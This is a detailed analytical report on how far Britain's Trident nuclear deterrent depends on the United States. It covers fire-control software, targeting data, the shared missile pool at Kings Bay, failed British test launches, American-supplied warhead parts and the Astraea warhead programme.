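The fire-control system is the hardest case for the government, because the missiles cannot be launched without it. According to the trade publication ISC Defence Intelligence (2026), the system calculates how each missile should fly, manages the target data, sets the order in which the warheads separate, and passes all this to the missile's guidance system. A recent American contract covers the system for both navies. About 87% of the work will be done in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, and 4% in Britain.

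If the fire-control system broke down at sea and the crew could not repair it, the submarine could not launch its missiles. If the United States stopped supporting the system, the copy on board would keep working unless its supplier had designed it to stop. Losing American support would therefore not affect an immediate launch, but it would matter later, as faults built up and spare parts ran out.

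The software could still contain a concealed fault, and if the fault caused a large enough guidance error, it could prevent the warhead from detonating as well as send the missile off course. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official who helped to arrange the sale of Trident II to Britain, explained why in evidence published as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Indispensable Ally?* (2017). Asked by an MP about a British test missile that reportedly veered towards Florida, he said that if a missile flies off in the wrong direction, the conditions for arming the warhead are not met and it does not detonate.

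The public evidence is good on what the fire-control system does and who makes it, but poor on how far British engineers can inspect or change the software. The 1963 treaty entitles Britain to the technical documents it needs for maintenance, but no public source shows whether these include the full source code.

### Target planning on shore

Before a patrol, planners on shore have to choose targets, find their coordinates and assign a missile and warhead to each. The crew can use the plans stored on board or receive new ones by radio. Plesch and John Ainslie, who coordinated the Scottish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, argued that this planning depends on American satellites and software.

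Some British targeting work relies on American information. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told the Sunday Herald that a British strategic weapons team at Corsham, in Wiltshire, had authority to receive American targeting information in support of NATO. The newspaper reported that the work required access to selected American nuclear plans "on a daily and continuing basis". Plesch's later report mentions a "formal interface" between the two countries' targeting systems.

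Allies who may strike the same enemy need to talk to each other even if each could carry out the strike alone. Otherwise two warheads might arrive at the same target, or one explosion might destroy the other country's warhead on its way in. This explains the daily access for NATO plans, but it does not show how much American data goes into the separate British plans.

If the data stopped, the submarine could still fire at everything in its stored plans. Plans against fixed targets such as Moscow would remain valid, but those against targets that move or change, such as mobile missile launchers, new bunkers and air defences, would go out of date within months or years. Public evidence on this point is mediocre. Kristensen thought it impossible to know how independent the British system was. He reasoned that it must be able to carry out strikes alone, but found that much of the planning appeared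 to depend heavily on the United States.

### Satellite navigation

The Trident missile itself does not use the American Global Positioning System (GPS), although people often claim that Trident needs American satellites to hit its targets. The government and Gower agree on this, and a weapon meant for use after a nuclear war could hardly rely on satellites that the war might destroy. The missile instead uses inertial guidance. Instruments on board measure every acceleration, and a computer adds these up to work out the missile's speed and position, then checks the result against the stars.

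If the submarine's estimate of its own position is wrong, the missile will tend to miss. The submarine also uses inertial navigation, which accumulates small errors between outside fixes. GPS provides excellent fixes, but the submarine has to put an aerial near the surface to get one.

The star sighting partly corrects for this. If the submarine is one nautical mile from where its instruments place it, "down" at its true position differs from "down" at its supposed position by one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, because the earth is round. The missile therefore leaves with its orientation wrong by about that much. The chosen star then appears slightly out of place in the guidance system's sighting, and the computer can use the difference to correct the course.

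Plesch wrote that former British launch control officers thought it would be "very difficult" to fire without satellites. In his notes, he attributes this to an anonymous former official, so it is hard to know what the officers meant. They may have meant that it would be difficult to fire with the usual accuracy. That would be compatible with the government's statement that the submarines "can readily operate" without GPS, because the government did not say they would operate equally well.

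Lower accuracy matters much less for a threat to cities than for a threat to buried missile silos. Gower cites an estimate that each British warhead may be up to eight to ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Blast radius grows with the cube root of explosive power, so it would be about twice as large as at Hiroshima. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed nearly everything within about 1.6 kilometres. A warhead that did the same within more than three kilometres could miss by several hundred metres and still destroy the middle of a city.

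Losing GPS would not affect the missile in flight. At worst, it would make the submarine's estimate of its own position less precise, which would reduce the missile's accuracy. The evidence is good for the claim about the missile and fair for the claim about the submarine.

### Gravity and weather data

Inertial instruments cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. Near an underwater mountain, the extra mass pulls a plumb line slightly to one side, and an uncorrected system would register this as movement or tilt. A deflection of ten seconds of arc, which is quite ordinary over a rough seabed, corresponds to about 310 metres on the earth's surface. Navies therefore map gravity and store the maps on board.

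There is very little public evidence that Britain gets its gravity data from the United States. A reader commenting at Reaction quotes a claim that gravitational information, along with GPS and targeting software, comes directly from the United States, and replies, "Yes and no." The claim is plausible, because the American navy has surveyed the oceans more thoroughly than anyone else. But gravity barely changes from one decade to the next, so cutting off new data would not affect a launch today from waters already mapped. It would reduce accuracy only if the submarine had to patrol somewhere new.

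There is no useful public evidence that a British launch depends on American weather data. Wind and air density push a warhead slightly off course during the last part of its fall, so a forecast would help a planner aiming at a small, hardened target. But Britain's Met Office produces its own global forecasts, and the crew could use seasonal averages instead. Losing American weather data would at most reduce accuracy slightly.

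### The 2006 statement and its critics

In June 2006 the Defence Committee asked the ministry to clarify Trident's technical dependence on the United States and to answer the argument that the deterrent was not truly independent. The ministry replied a month later, in the UK Government's *'[T]he UK Trident system is fully operationally independent of the US'* (2006), that the instruction to fire would be sent using "entirely UK codes and UK equipment" and that all command and control procedures were independent. It added that any successor to Trident would need the same degree of operational independence. Ministers have kept to this position. In March 2025 Lord Coaker said the deterrent was "completely operationally independent", as the UK Defence Journal (2025) reported.

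The committee had asked what Britain depended on America for, and the ministry's 2006 reply mainly listed areas of independence. The reply is convincing about codes, communications and satellite navigation, but it does not mention fire-control software or target planning. Its conclusion about operational independence is still probably right, because neither would give Washington a veto at the time of launch.

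Ainslie's best argument concerned the two missing subjects. According to Plesch, he set out in detail how British reliance on American software and satellite-generated targeting data would allow the United States to interfere with a launch. Britain does rely on both, but to interfere, the Americans would need either a live connection to the submarine or something they had planted in the system beforehand. A live connection is unlikely, because a submarine on patrol avoids transmitting and the firing message reaches it under British encryption. Something planted beforehand is harder to dismiss, and the 2006 statement does not address it.

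*The Future of Britain's WMD* (Plesch, 2006) proposes a "1940 requirement" that Britain have a weapon it can rely on if it stands alone, as it did after the fall of France. Plesch thinks Trident fails this requirement because the United States has economic, technical and military ways to stop Britain using it, and these grow stronger the longer a quarrel lasts. Quinlan replied that in an extreme emergency Britain could "launch the missiles whether the Americans say so or not". Plesch called it "simply naive" to expect Washington to stand by in a world at nuclear war, and wrote that it could jam British communications or attack them physically.

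The United States could threaten to attack the transmitters Britain uses to contact its submarines, but it could make the same threat to France. The threat does not depend on who built the missiles, so a purely British missile would not remove it. Carrying it out would also be frightening, because a submarine captain who suddenly lost all contact with Britain might begin the checks that lead to opening the prime minister's letter of last resort. Plesch's argument is much stronger when he limits it to how long Britain could keep Trident working without American support, and he and Quinlan hardly disagree about that.

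Plesch also writes that the United States knows roughly where the British submarines are because they are assigned to NATO. He refers in one passage to their "location and deployments" and in another to only "a general idea" of where they are, and relies on unnamed sources for both. Assigning a submarine to NATO does not by itself require anyone to reveal its patrol area.

British Pugwash, the national branch of an international movement of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons, concentrates on supply. Its briefing *Aspects of UK Nuclear Weapons Possession* argues that the two treaties "lock the UK into dependence on the USA" for procuring nuclear weapons. In March 2026 the group held a webinar at which Paul Ingram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and David Cullen of the think tank BASIC considered whether Britain could realistically build a truly independent system,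 or whether it had to choose between depending on the United States and giving up nuclear weapons (British Pugwash, 2026). The government could accept all of Pugwash's argument about procurement and still maintain its own claim about launching.

Two American witnesses told Parliament much the same thing within a week of each other in October 2025. One was Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who had earlier run arms control policy at the State Department. At the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, Lord Watts asked her how independent the systems were, since they seemed to rely on American cooperation. She said Britain had independent command and control, and that decisions on nuclear use belonged "very much to the Prime Minister". Asked next about the missiles, she said she was confident the supply arrangements would continue.

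Miller was blunter in his evidence for the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025). "Of course, a US Administration could turn off support for Trident," he said, though he thought it would be a "huge and fundamental break" with the two countries' joint interests. He also said that Britain makes no strategic ballistic missiles, so it must depend on someone for them, and "it is us or the French". Both witnesses have spent their careers building the alliance and would like Britain to trust it, which gives Miller's admission more weight. The power he described was to stop supporting the force, which takes effect over time.

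### A launch tonight and a launch in five years

Suppose Washington ended all cooperation at midnight. The submarine on patrol would still have its missiles, with British warheads already fitted, and its fire-control system, stored targets and navigation equipment. It would have British codes and a letter from the prime minister in the safe. Barring a concealed fault, it could fire as well as it could the day before. (In peacetime "tonight" may mean several days from now, since the boat would first have to come to higher readiness, but this delay is a British choice.)

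The definition of operational independence does not cover American contributions made before a launch. Whichever submarine is on patrol in five years will have returned to port many times by then and taken on American spare parts, software updates and probably different missiles. Estimates of how long the force could operate without these contributions range from eighteen months to more than a decade.

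The force could therefore decline and still meet the definition. If Britain had eight working missiles at sea one year, four a few years later and finally one, the prime minister could still fire whatever missiles remained without asking anybody, and ministers could truthfully call the force operationally independent throughout. Marion Messmer of Chatham House, who appeared beside Gottemoeller, warned that Britain would not be able to field the missiles if nobody could service them in the long term.

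## The shared missile pool and servicing at Kings Bay

The missiles Britain has bought sit among the US Navy's at Kings Bay, in a common stock usually called the missile pool. A submarine crew collecting missiles takes whichever are ready.

### Owned or leased

Reputable sources disagree about whether Britain owns any missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in 2020 that Britain "does not own the missiles but leases them", and the UK Defence Journal also describes a lease. British ministers have always described a purchase. Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, shows George Younger, then defence secretary, referring to "United Kingdom-owned missiles". Recent official wording is more careful. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, wrote in February 2026 that Britain "buys title to an agreed number of a shared stock", in an answer reproduced in Parallel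 Parliament's *Trident Missiles* (2026). The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025) uses nearly the same phrase.

American officials agree with the ministers. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, then head of Strategic Systems Programs, was describing his own office's work when he told Congress that the United States "sells" Britain the whole weapon system apart from the warheads (Wolfe 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). The 1963 treaty is also a sales agreement in both name and terms.

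Britain therefore owns a number of missiles but not particular ones, much as a farmer who stores ten tonnes of wheat in a shared silo owns that amount but not specific grains. Britain's yearly payments are for upkeep. A minister's answer in CND's *Anne-Marie Trevelyan MP questions government on Trident D-5 missile* describes an annual contribution to maintaining the stock, based on Britain's share of it. The idea that Britain leases the missiles probably comes from these payments and from the way it returns missiles to America and receives different ones.

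Whether Britain owns or leases its Trident missiles matters less in practice than the argument over it suggests. Because Britain bought them, the United States has no obvious legal ground for recalling them from British submarines, as a lessor usually could when a lease ended. But if the United States refused to release British missiles stored in Georgia, ownership would help Britain little, because no court could force the United States to hand them over.

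### How many missiles Britain has

By May 1996 Britain had bought 44 missiles, according to an answer by the minister James Arbuthnot in Hansard (1996). An MP replied that American figures showed seven more on order for 1997 and another seven for 1998. Arbuthnot later confirmed in Hansard that the Pentagon had placed a contract for the first seven in November 1996. The two batches bring the total to 58. The government had planned to buy a further seven but cancelled them in its 1998 defence review.

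The figure of 58 missiles that SIPRI gives for the whole pool is almost certainly the number Britain bought. The pool must be larger than that, because the United States has fourteen Trident submarines with room for twenty missiles each.

Britain had to negotiate to cancel its last batch of missiles. Lord Gilbert, a defence minister, said that Britain would go on buying missile components to protect the production line, keeping some as spares and selling the rest back to the United States (Hansard, 1998). The following January the defence secretary, George Robertson, said he had authorised $100.6 million of components for one American fiscal year (Hansard, 1999).

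Britain had fired 12 missiles by 2024, all in tests, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies count cited by Naval Technology. If all 12 came from the British share and none were replaced, 46 are left. Three submarines with eight missiles each would need 24, leaving 22 for storage, servicing and future tests. The submarines used to carry more, and HMS Vigilant collected 14 in one visit in 1997 (Hansard, 1997).

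### From Georgia to Scotland and back

Britain draws its missiles from storage at Kings Bay, where they are kept complete except for their warheads. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Trident missile testing* (2017), Admiral Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, described how the British choose them: "Well, we'll have that one and that one". The main advantage of a common stock is that a submarine can hand in missiles that are due for work and leave with others that are ready, without waiting. If Britain had to get the same missiles back, it would need either a larger reserve or to keep the submarine in Georgia until the work was finished.

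After a long refit, a submarine normally fires one unarmed missile off Florida to prove that the boat and crew can carry out a launch. The navy calls this a demonstration and shakedown operation. The boat then loads its remaining missiles, still without warheads, and sails for Scotland.

Staff at Coulport fit the British warheads and can store missiles, but they do not overhaul the missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Delivering the UK's Nuclear Deterrent as a National Endeavour* (2024) originally credited Coulport with the "storage, processing and maintenance" of both the missile and the warhead. Three weeks later, the ministry issued a correction slip that limited Coulport's role with the missile to storage.

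The missile then goes on patrol. Patrols have recently lasted about six months or longer, according to *Royal Navy Vanguard class nuclear armed submarine movements* (2026) by Nukewatch, a campaign group that monitors the submarines' departures and returns. Between patrols the missile can stay in its tube, where the crew can do minor servicing. Eventually staff at Coulport remove the warheads and the submarine carries the missile back to Georgia. Technicians there inspect it, replace aged parts and return it to the stock, from which it may next go to an American submarine.

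The best public figure for the time between missile overhauls is seven to eight years. John Nott, the defence secretary who made the arrangement, said in Hansard (1982) that Kings Bay would refurbish the missiles at the end of each submarine's "seven to eight year commission", its time in service between major refits. Younger confirmed in 1987 that missile refurbishment and submarine refits would coincide. The interval therefore depended on the submarine's refits, not on a fixed expiry date for the missile.

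The refits have not kept to that plan. HMS Vanguard entered the dockyard at Devonport in December 2015 for a refit that should have taken three years and came out in May 2023, as Tringham (2023) reported for Janes. When one submarine's refit overruns, the others have to serve longer before their own. Their missiles may then stay aboard for more than eight years, unless the submarines make extra trips to Kings Bay. In October 2026 Nukewatch saw three of the four submarines at sea at once, which is rare. It thought the most likely explanation was an exercise, followed by a visit to Kings Bay to change missiles.

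Missing an overhaul would not make a missile useless the next morning, and how fast the stock would decline is a separate question.

### Why Britain chose Georgia

Britain serviced its Polaris missiles itself at Coulport, with American spares and technical support, and at first intended to do the same for Trident. On 9 September 1982 Nott announced that the Trident missiles would instead be serviced at Kings Bay, where the Americans were already planning a large facility for their own missiles.

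Britain chose to have the missiles processed in Georgia, rather than at Coulport, to save money. In an answer recorded in Hansard, Adam Butler, the minister for defence procurement, put the saving at about £700 million at 1984–85 prices. That was about 7.5% of the £9,285 million that the whole Trident programme was then expected to cost.

Britain agreed to pay for its use of Kings Bay on terms that Butler's predecessor, Geoffrey Pattie, set out in Hansard. It would pay a proportionate share of the capital cost of the facilities both navies used, the cost of any extra facilities the agreement required, and the running costs of the British workload. Butler put the capital share at $70 million in 1983 dollars (Hansard, 1985), and his estimate of the savings already took that payment into account.

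John Lee, another defence minister, added an argument about quality in Hansard (1985). He said Britain would benefit from the very high priority the United States gives its own strategic weapons, and from what it learned by running a much larger Trident force. This is a decent argument, because the Americans cannot let Kings Bay decline without harming their own submarines, whereas a small British plant would have had to compete for money with everything else in the defence budget.

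But the £700 million figure did not include the value of being able to overhaul missiles in Britain, an ability the country gave up along with the Polaris workforce. The risk of relying on the United States must have seemed remote in 1982, when Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan were in office. Restoring that ability now would be slow and expensive.

Britain's rights at Kings Bay are also hard to judge from outside. When an MP asked Nott to publish the agreement, he refused because its terms were classified, according to Hansard (1982). Pattie later said the two governments had put the cost-sharing principles into an amendment to the "classified minutes" that accompany the Polaris Sales Agreement. The minutes could strengthen or weaken the published treaty's qualified promise of maintenance.

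Britain seems to have no separate servicing contract that the United States could allow to lapse. When an MP asked about extending one, a minister replied that the Polaris Sales Agreement covers maintenance and that he had not discussed changing the arrangement (Parallel Parliament).

### Life extension

The Trident II D5 was designed in the 1980s, and both navies will need it for decades. The US Navy has therefore replaced the missile's ageing electronics. The first life-extended missiles joined its fleet in 2017 and should last into the 2040s, according to Wolfe. The Royal Navy has not published a timetable for switching to them.

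Britain has committed £821.5 million to this work, according to Naval Technology, which took the figures from a parliamentary answer. Of this, £320.5 million is for the life extension itself, £361 million for prolonging the life of the rocket motors, and £140 million for sustaining key components. If Britain has 46 missiles left, the total comes to about £18 million per missile.

The Dreadnought submarines will enter service with these missiles and will almost certainly outlast them. Wolfe told Congress that building more would not be practical, because some parts are obsolete and the industry that made them has shrunk. The Americans are instead developing a second life-extended version, with new guidance and electronics but largely the same rocket motor technology. It should reach the American fleet in 2039. Unless Britain finds another missile, it will need to buy the new version during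 the Dreadnoughts' lifetime.

In February 2026, Pollard answered a question about whether Britain would build up its stock of spare parts. He said the joint programmes would supply enough "missile packages, including spares" for British needs. He was promising supply, which is different from holding a British reserve that would last if supply stopped.

A supply shortage in the United States could delay British missiles even if nobody in Washington intended it. Wolfe described an American supply chain that relies on single suppliers for critical components, and a rocket-motor industry that declined after the space shuttle retired. Demand for motors is now rising because several other American missile programmes need them too. In a shortage, the two navies would have to agree on whose missiles to delay, and the US Navy holds the factory contracts.

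### The common missile compartment

The Dreadnoughts and the American Columbia class have a common missile compartment, the section of the hull that holds the launch tubes and the equipment around them. The two governments share the cost of the joint work, which began in 2006, according to Thompson (2024) in *US, UK Commemorate Strategic Partnership Milestone at 200th Joint Steering Task Group*.

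Each Dreadnought will have 12 tubes, four fewer than a Vanguard. The Ministry of Defence's *Future Nuclear Deterrent Update to Parliament 2022* (2022) reported that the shipyard at Barrow had received all 12 for the first boat and built them into its missile compartment. Wolfe expects the common design to make it easier to mix the two navies' missiles and to maintain both fleets in the same way.

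It also makes the dependence harder to undo, because a government that wanted a different missile in the 2040s would have to find one that fitted these tubes or rebuild the missile compartments of four submarines.

### Who runs the work

Two project officers, one from each navy, run the arrangement from day to day. The American officer heads Strategic Systems Programs, and the British officer is a rear admiral with the title Chief Strategic Systems Executive. A Joint Steering Task Group, set up in 1963, advises them on new equipment and on how British and American parts fit together. It held its 200th meeting at Kings Bay in December 2023. It has met just over three times a year on average, and continued to meet through several quarrels between presidents and prime ministers.

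Britain buys most of what it needs through the US Navy, not directly from the manufacturers. Wolfe explained that the treaty allows his office to place British orders on American contracts, on the same terms as its own. General Dynamics Mission Systems supports the fire-control system for both navies. A smaller firm, Systems Planning and Analysis, has a $67.5 million contract that includes engineering support unique to the British system. According to Naval Technology, 2% of that work will take place in Britain.

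Buying through the US Navy is cheap because Britain shares the economies of scale of a much larger order. But if the Navy stopped placing Britain's orders, Britain could not simply order directly from Lockheed Martin, because the company's contracts are with the Pentagon and it would need American permission to export anything.

Some of the Americans work in Britain. In June 2025 Wolfe visited Barrow to thank the American military, civilian and industry staff there. *SSP Recognizes UK-Based Workforce During 70th Anniversary* (Thompson, 2025), a US Navy article about the visit, describes the force they support as "sovereign" and "operationally independent".

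### The failed tests of 2016 and 2024

In June 2016 HMS Vengeance, which had just been refitted, fired an unarmed missile off Florida, and something went wrong after launch. The government did not disclose the failure, so MPs did not know about it when they voted a month later to build the Dreadnought submarines. The Sunday Times revealed it in January 2017. Michael Fallon, the defence secretary, then told the Commons that the submarine and its crew had passed their tests, but he would not say what had happened to the missile. He also declined to appear before the Defence Committee the next day.

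The committee heard from Lord West and from Michael Clarke, a defence academic who advised it. Clarke thought the guidance system had failed. He pointed to American press reports that the missile had to be diverted into the ocean to destroy itself, and to unconfirmed information that it had been heading towards Florida. West suspected a fault in the telemetry, the measurements that a test missile sends back by radio. In that case the missile might have been flying correctly, and the range staff would have destroyed it only because they could not be sure.

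The difference matters because missiles on patrol do not carry this telemetry equipment. If West was right, the failure had little bearing on whether an armed missile would work, whereas Clarke's explanation meant it could have exposed a fault in missiles that both navies had at sea. Diverting the missile is consistent with either explanation, and both men admitted they were partly guessing.

The next British test also failed. In January 2024 HMS Vanguard, after a seven-year refit, launched a missile with the defence secretary, Grant Shapps, and the head of the navy on board. The Sun reported that the missile left its tube but its first-stage motor did not ignite, so it fell into the sea close to the submarine. Shapps told Parliament that the anomaly was specific to the test and had no implications for the wider stock of missiles. He gave no technical explanation, so nobody outside the programme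 can check this. The last publicly known successful British firing was in 2012.

Britain's two consecutive test failures reveal very little about the missile's reliability because Britain tests so rarely. Two failures in 12 launches give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 48% for the true failure rate. American tests narrow this range considerably. Four American launches in September 2025 brought the number of successful flights to 197, according to *Successful Trident II D5 Life Extension (D5LE) Launches Demonstrate Continued Readiness* (Crew-Kelly, 2025). The total appears to cover both navies, since Clarke counted the British launch of 2016 in the same series. He also said that the missile had not failed between 1989 and 2016. If the two British failures are the only ones since 1989, the missile has failed in about 1% of launches.

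It is odd that both known failures were among the 12 British flights. If two failures fell at random among all 199 flights, the chance of this would be about 1 in 300. British firings may differ in some way, for example because they follow such long refits, although neither failure has publicly been blamed on the submarine. It may also be bad luck. The Americans publish a running total of successes but not of failures, and a single unreported American failure would make the pattern less striking.

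British confidence in the missile rests mainly on American tests. Clarke told the committee that the Americans conduct about five a year, while Britain had conducted five in 16 years. He said that Britain is "really testing the boats" and relies on the American results for the missiles. This is reasonable as long as both navies draw from one stock and the Americans share what they learn. If Britain had to keep a separate stock of ageing missiles, it would learn less about them from each new American test.

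Britain also needs the American test range. West said the United States pays for effectively everything on it, including the aircraft, the satellites and the equipment on Ascension Island, a British territory near where the missile's flight ends. A joint team assesses each British firing, and the Royal Navy has to fit its tests between American ones.

### What Washington told Moscow

The United States also holds information about British missiles that it can pass to others. In February 2011 the Daily Telegraph, using diplomatic cables obtained by WikiLeaks, reported that Washington had agreed to give Russia the serial numbers of the Trident missiles it transferred to Britain. It did so as part of the negotiations for New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The newspaper suggested that the serial numbers could help Russia work out the size of the British arsenal,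 which Britain did not fully disclose. It also reported that Britain had refused an American request for permission to hand over data on the performance of British missiles.

The State Department denied there was a secret deal. Its spokesman, P. J. Crowley, said that the United States had been notifying Russia of missile transfers to Britain under the first START treaty, signed in 1991, and that New START continued the practice. He said this did not compromise the British deterrent.

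Crowley's explanation is convincing but incomplete. A treaty that counts American missiles has to account for those that leave the American stock, or Russia could suspect the United States of hiding missiles in Britain. Serial numbers would not help anyone find a submarine or stop a warhead, but over the years they could give Russia a fair idea of how many missiles Britain had taken. The duty to report them also came from a treaty that Britain had not signed.

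## Warhead design, American parts and the replacement warhead

The warhead is arguably the most British part of Trident after the submarines. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), a state-owned body in Berkshire, designs and makes warheads at Aldermaston and assembles them at nearby Burghfield. It has about 9,500 staff, 3,800 of them scientists and engineers, according to the Ministry of Defence. But the warhead has to fit an American missile, and Britain buys several of the warhead's parts from the United States.

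### What goes into a warhead

The core of a warhead is its nuclear explosive package, which holds the nuclear materials and the conventional explosive that sets them off. AWE makes the British package, which needs several non-nuclear parts to work as a weapon. Britain buys at least three of these parts from the United States: the neutron initiator, the gas transfer system, and the arming, fuzing and firing system (Harries, 2020, *Will America Help Britain Build a New Nuclear Warhead?*). It also buys the aeroshell, as Chatham House notes.

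| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive package | Produces the nuclear explosion | AWE, to a design related to an American one |
| Arming, fuzing and firing system | Keeps the warhead safe until it is in flight, then sets it off at the right moment | United States |
| Neutron initiator | Helps to start the nuclear reaction | United States |
| Gas transfer system | Stores tritium gas and feeds it to the explosive package | United States |
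| Aeroshell | Protects everything inside from the heat of re-entry | United States |

Harries could count only publicly known purchases, so there may be others. AWE makes the hardest and most secret part of the weapon, but the warhead would be unreliable or useless if any American part were missing.

### How closely Holbrook resembles the W76

The current British warhead, Holbrook, resembles the American W76, built between 1978 and 1987. American weapons laboratories call the designs similar, though how similar they are is secret. Harries notes that people sometimes describe Holbrook as an "Anglicized" W76.

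Most of the clues come from American documents. Hans Kristensen published a declassified 1999 paper on W76 maintenance in which American officials called the British version the "UK Trident System". In March 2011 Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, reported the first "W76-1 United Kingdom trials test". Sandia described the results as critical to Britain's "implementation" of the W76-1, the refurbished W76. Kristensen concluded in FAS's *British Submarines to Receive Upgraded US Nuclear Warhead* that Britain would get the complete American weapon.

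That conclusion goes too far, because the Mutual Defence Agreement forbids the transfer of complete weapons and there is a simpler explanation. The UK government (2015) said in reply to a freedom of information request that it was putting a new arming, fuzing and firing system, the Mk4A, into its existing warhead because the old system was becoming obsolete. Sandia would have had to check that the new system worked in the British weapon, and its staff may have used the American name as shorthand. Even so, Holbrook received a system developed for the refurbished W76, which is good evidence that the two warheads are closely related.

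(The names are confusing. Holbrook and the "UK Mark 4" are the same warhead, and since the upgrade, which AWE finished in 2023, officials have called it the Mk4A.)

Britain replaced an obsolete fuze with one that also suited American war plans. The United States was retiring its Peacekeeper missiles, its main weapon against hardened targets such as missile silos, and wanted its submarines to cover some of those targets. According to FAS's *Small Fuze Big Effect* (2007), the new fuze would significantly improve the W76's ability to destroy them. Britain got the same improvement, although a force meant to threaten Moscow had much less need of it.

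The ministry calls the design of the Mk4A warhead "sovereign to the UK". American officials have used "sovereign" more narrowly, for the British explosive package alone, according to *Dependent Deterrent?*, Harries's 2021 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. In this sense, the word seems to mean that British scientists settle the design of the package, build it and answer for its safety. The government has not spelled this out, and in March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that the government had no clear definition of "sovereign capabilities" in general.

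### Tritium and other parts that wear out

Some warhead parts, called limited-life components, decay or wear out long before the rest and need replacing on a schedule. In American warheads the main ones are the tritium gas containers, the neutron generators (Britain's neutron initiators do the same job) and some power supplies. American technicians typically replace the gas containers every several years and the neutron generators less often. Britain keeps its own replacement intervals secret, but they are probably similar because it buys its gas transfer systems and initiators from the United States.

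Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of a warhead's explosion. Half of any quantity decays in 12.3 years, a loss of about 5.5% a year, so the warhead's performance eventually becomes unreliable unless somebody replaces the gas. Stocks of tritium shrink in storage at the same rate. The plutonium in the warhead has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so Britain can keep a stock of it almost indefinitely.

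Britain made its own tritium at Chapelcross, in south-west Scotland, until the reactors there closed in 2004. It now has no reactor making tritium for weapons. The United States produces tritium in power reactors in Tennessee, and the Mutual Defence Agreement allows it to transfer such material to Britain. The British government published the size of its military stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in 1998, but it has published no comparable figure for tritium, so outsiders cannot tell how much Britain holds or how much has come from the United States.

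A country can manage for a while without making tritium. The United States stopped production in 1988 and did not resume until 2003, and in between it recycled tritium from the warheads it was retiring after the Cold War. This worked because the American arsenal was shrinking faster than the tritium was decaying. Britain can also purify and reuse old gas, but it raised its warhead ceiling in 2021 and has few surplus weapons to draw on. If it had exactly enough tritium for 225 warheads and received no more, it would have enough for about 128 ten years later.

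Besides tritium, Britain would need the gas transfer system that holds it, which is also American. AWE has handled tritium for decades and could probably learn to make the system. It would then have to prove, without a nuclear test, that a warhead fitted with the British version still worked. The neutron initiator would present a similar problem. The government keeps its stocks of these parts secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any would run out before the missiles did.

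### Astraea and the W93

In February 2020 the government committed to replacing Holbrook. The new warhead is called Astraea, or the A21/Mk7, where A21 is the British warhead and Mk7 the American aeroshell around it. The United States is developing its own new warhead, the W93, for the same aeroshell. Breaking Defense reported that an official strategy paper in 2024 described Astraea as a "sovereign" warhead that Britain would develop "in parallel" with the W93.

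Astraea will contain explosives that are less likely to go off in an accident, and technology from a British-American research project called the Joint Technology Demonstrator, according to *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing* (West, 2025). It may also be more powerful than Holbrook. *UK ratchets up nuclear spending, with new warhead and delivery planes* (Höller, 2026) cites an outside estimate of 90 to 455 kilotons, compared with 80 to 100 for Holbrook. That range is not very informative, because its ends are just the usual estimates for the W76 and the W88, the two main warheads on American submarines.

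The two schedules are tied mainly because of the aeroshell. AWE cannot settle Astraea's size, shape or weight distribution until it knows those of the Mk7. The two warheads will also share some non-nuclear parts, which AWE cannot settle until the Americans choose theirs, and the finished warhead must be certified to fly on the American missile. If Britain moved first, it would have to guess at American decisions and might have to redo expensive work. But waiting can delay other projects. In 2020 an official told MPs that AWE's planned factory for enriched uranium parts, Pegasus, was on hold until more was known about the new warhead.

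It is less clear that Britain needed a new warhead. Officials and independent analysts told Höller that Britain had little choice, because it could not keep refurbishing Holbrook once the United States stopped using the Mk4A aeroshell. But the United States has refurbished the W76 to last into the 2040s, and Harries pointed out in 2020 that the W93 might serve alongside it. As long as the W76-1 stays in service, the United States has to support its aeroshell, and Britain could keep using it too.

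Harries suggested better reasons for a replacement. AWE might be unable to remake some ageing material in Holbrook, or missile defences might improve. A fault caused by ageing would also be more dangerous for Britain than for the United States, because Britain has only one type of warhead. These reasons are all plausible, but the government had not publicly argued for any of them when he wrote.

### The 2020 appeal to Congress

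The British public first heard of the decision to replace Holbrook from American officials, who mentioned it to Congress and reporters in February 2020 while asking for money for the W93 warhead. The Trump administration wanted $53 million for the first phase of work on the W93 and another $32 million for the Navy's Mk7 aeroshell. Many Democrats in Congress doubted the urgency because they had not expected to pay for the W93 for another two years.

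In April Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, wrote to members of the relevant congressional committees. He called their support in that year's budget "critical" to Britain's new warhead and said the long-term future of the British deterrent also depended on it. Foreign defence ministers rarely lobby Congress over an American weapon, and Wallace had not made the same case to Parliament.

House appropriators cut the $53 million anyway, and a stopgap budget that autumn left out the W93. A committee of MPs asked Stephen Lovegrove, the ministry's top official, about the consequences. He would not say what the British warhead would cost even if the American one went ahead, according to The Guardian's *US nuclear warhead standoff ‘has significant implications for UK’*. Congress eventually funded the W93. In December, Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee,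 said of the request, "I think the U.K. is pushing a lot of that." He was not convinced the money was needed immediately.

Wallace probably exaggerated the urgency. The House had originally approved the money for the Mk7, which Britain most obviously needed. In 2021 BBC Newsnight reported that AWE's factories were not yet able to produce a new warhead, so British production did not require the Americans to start at once. The lobbying was meant to protect the W93 from cuts that the left of the Democratic Party favoured, according to the BBC's *Replacing Trident could take the UK-US 'special relationship' to "new heights"*. Harries replied that design work can begin long before a factory is ready, and that a late American start could still have delayed Britain's factories.

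The appropriators were arguing about American priorities, and nobody in this episode wanted to harm Britain. The dispute was over less than half a percent of the W93's estimated cost of $14.4 billion, but it led a British defence secretary to declare his country's deterrent at risk.

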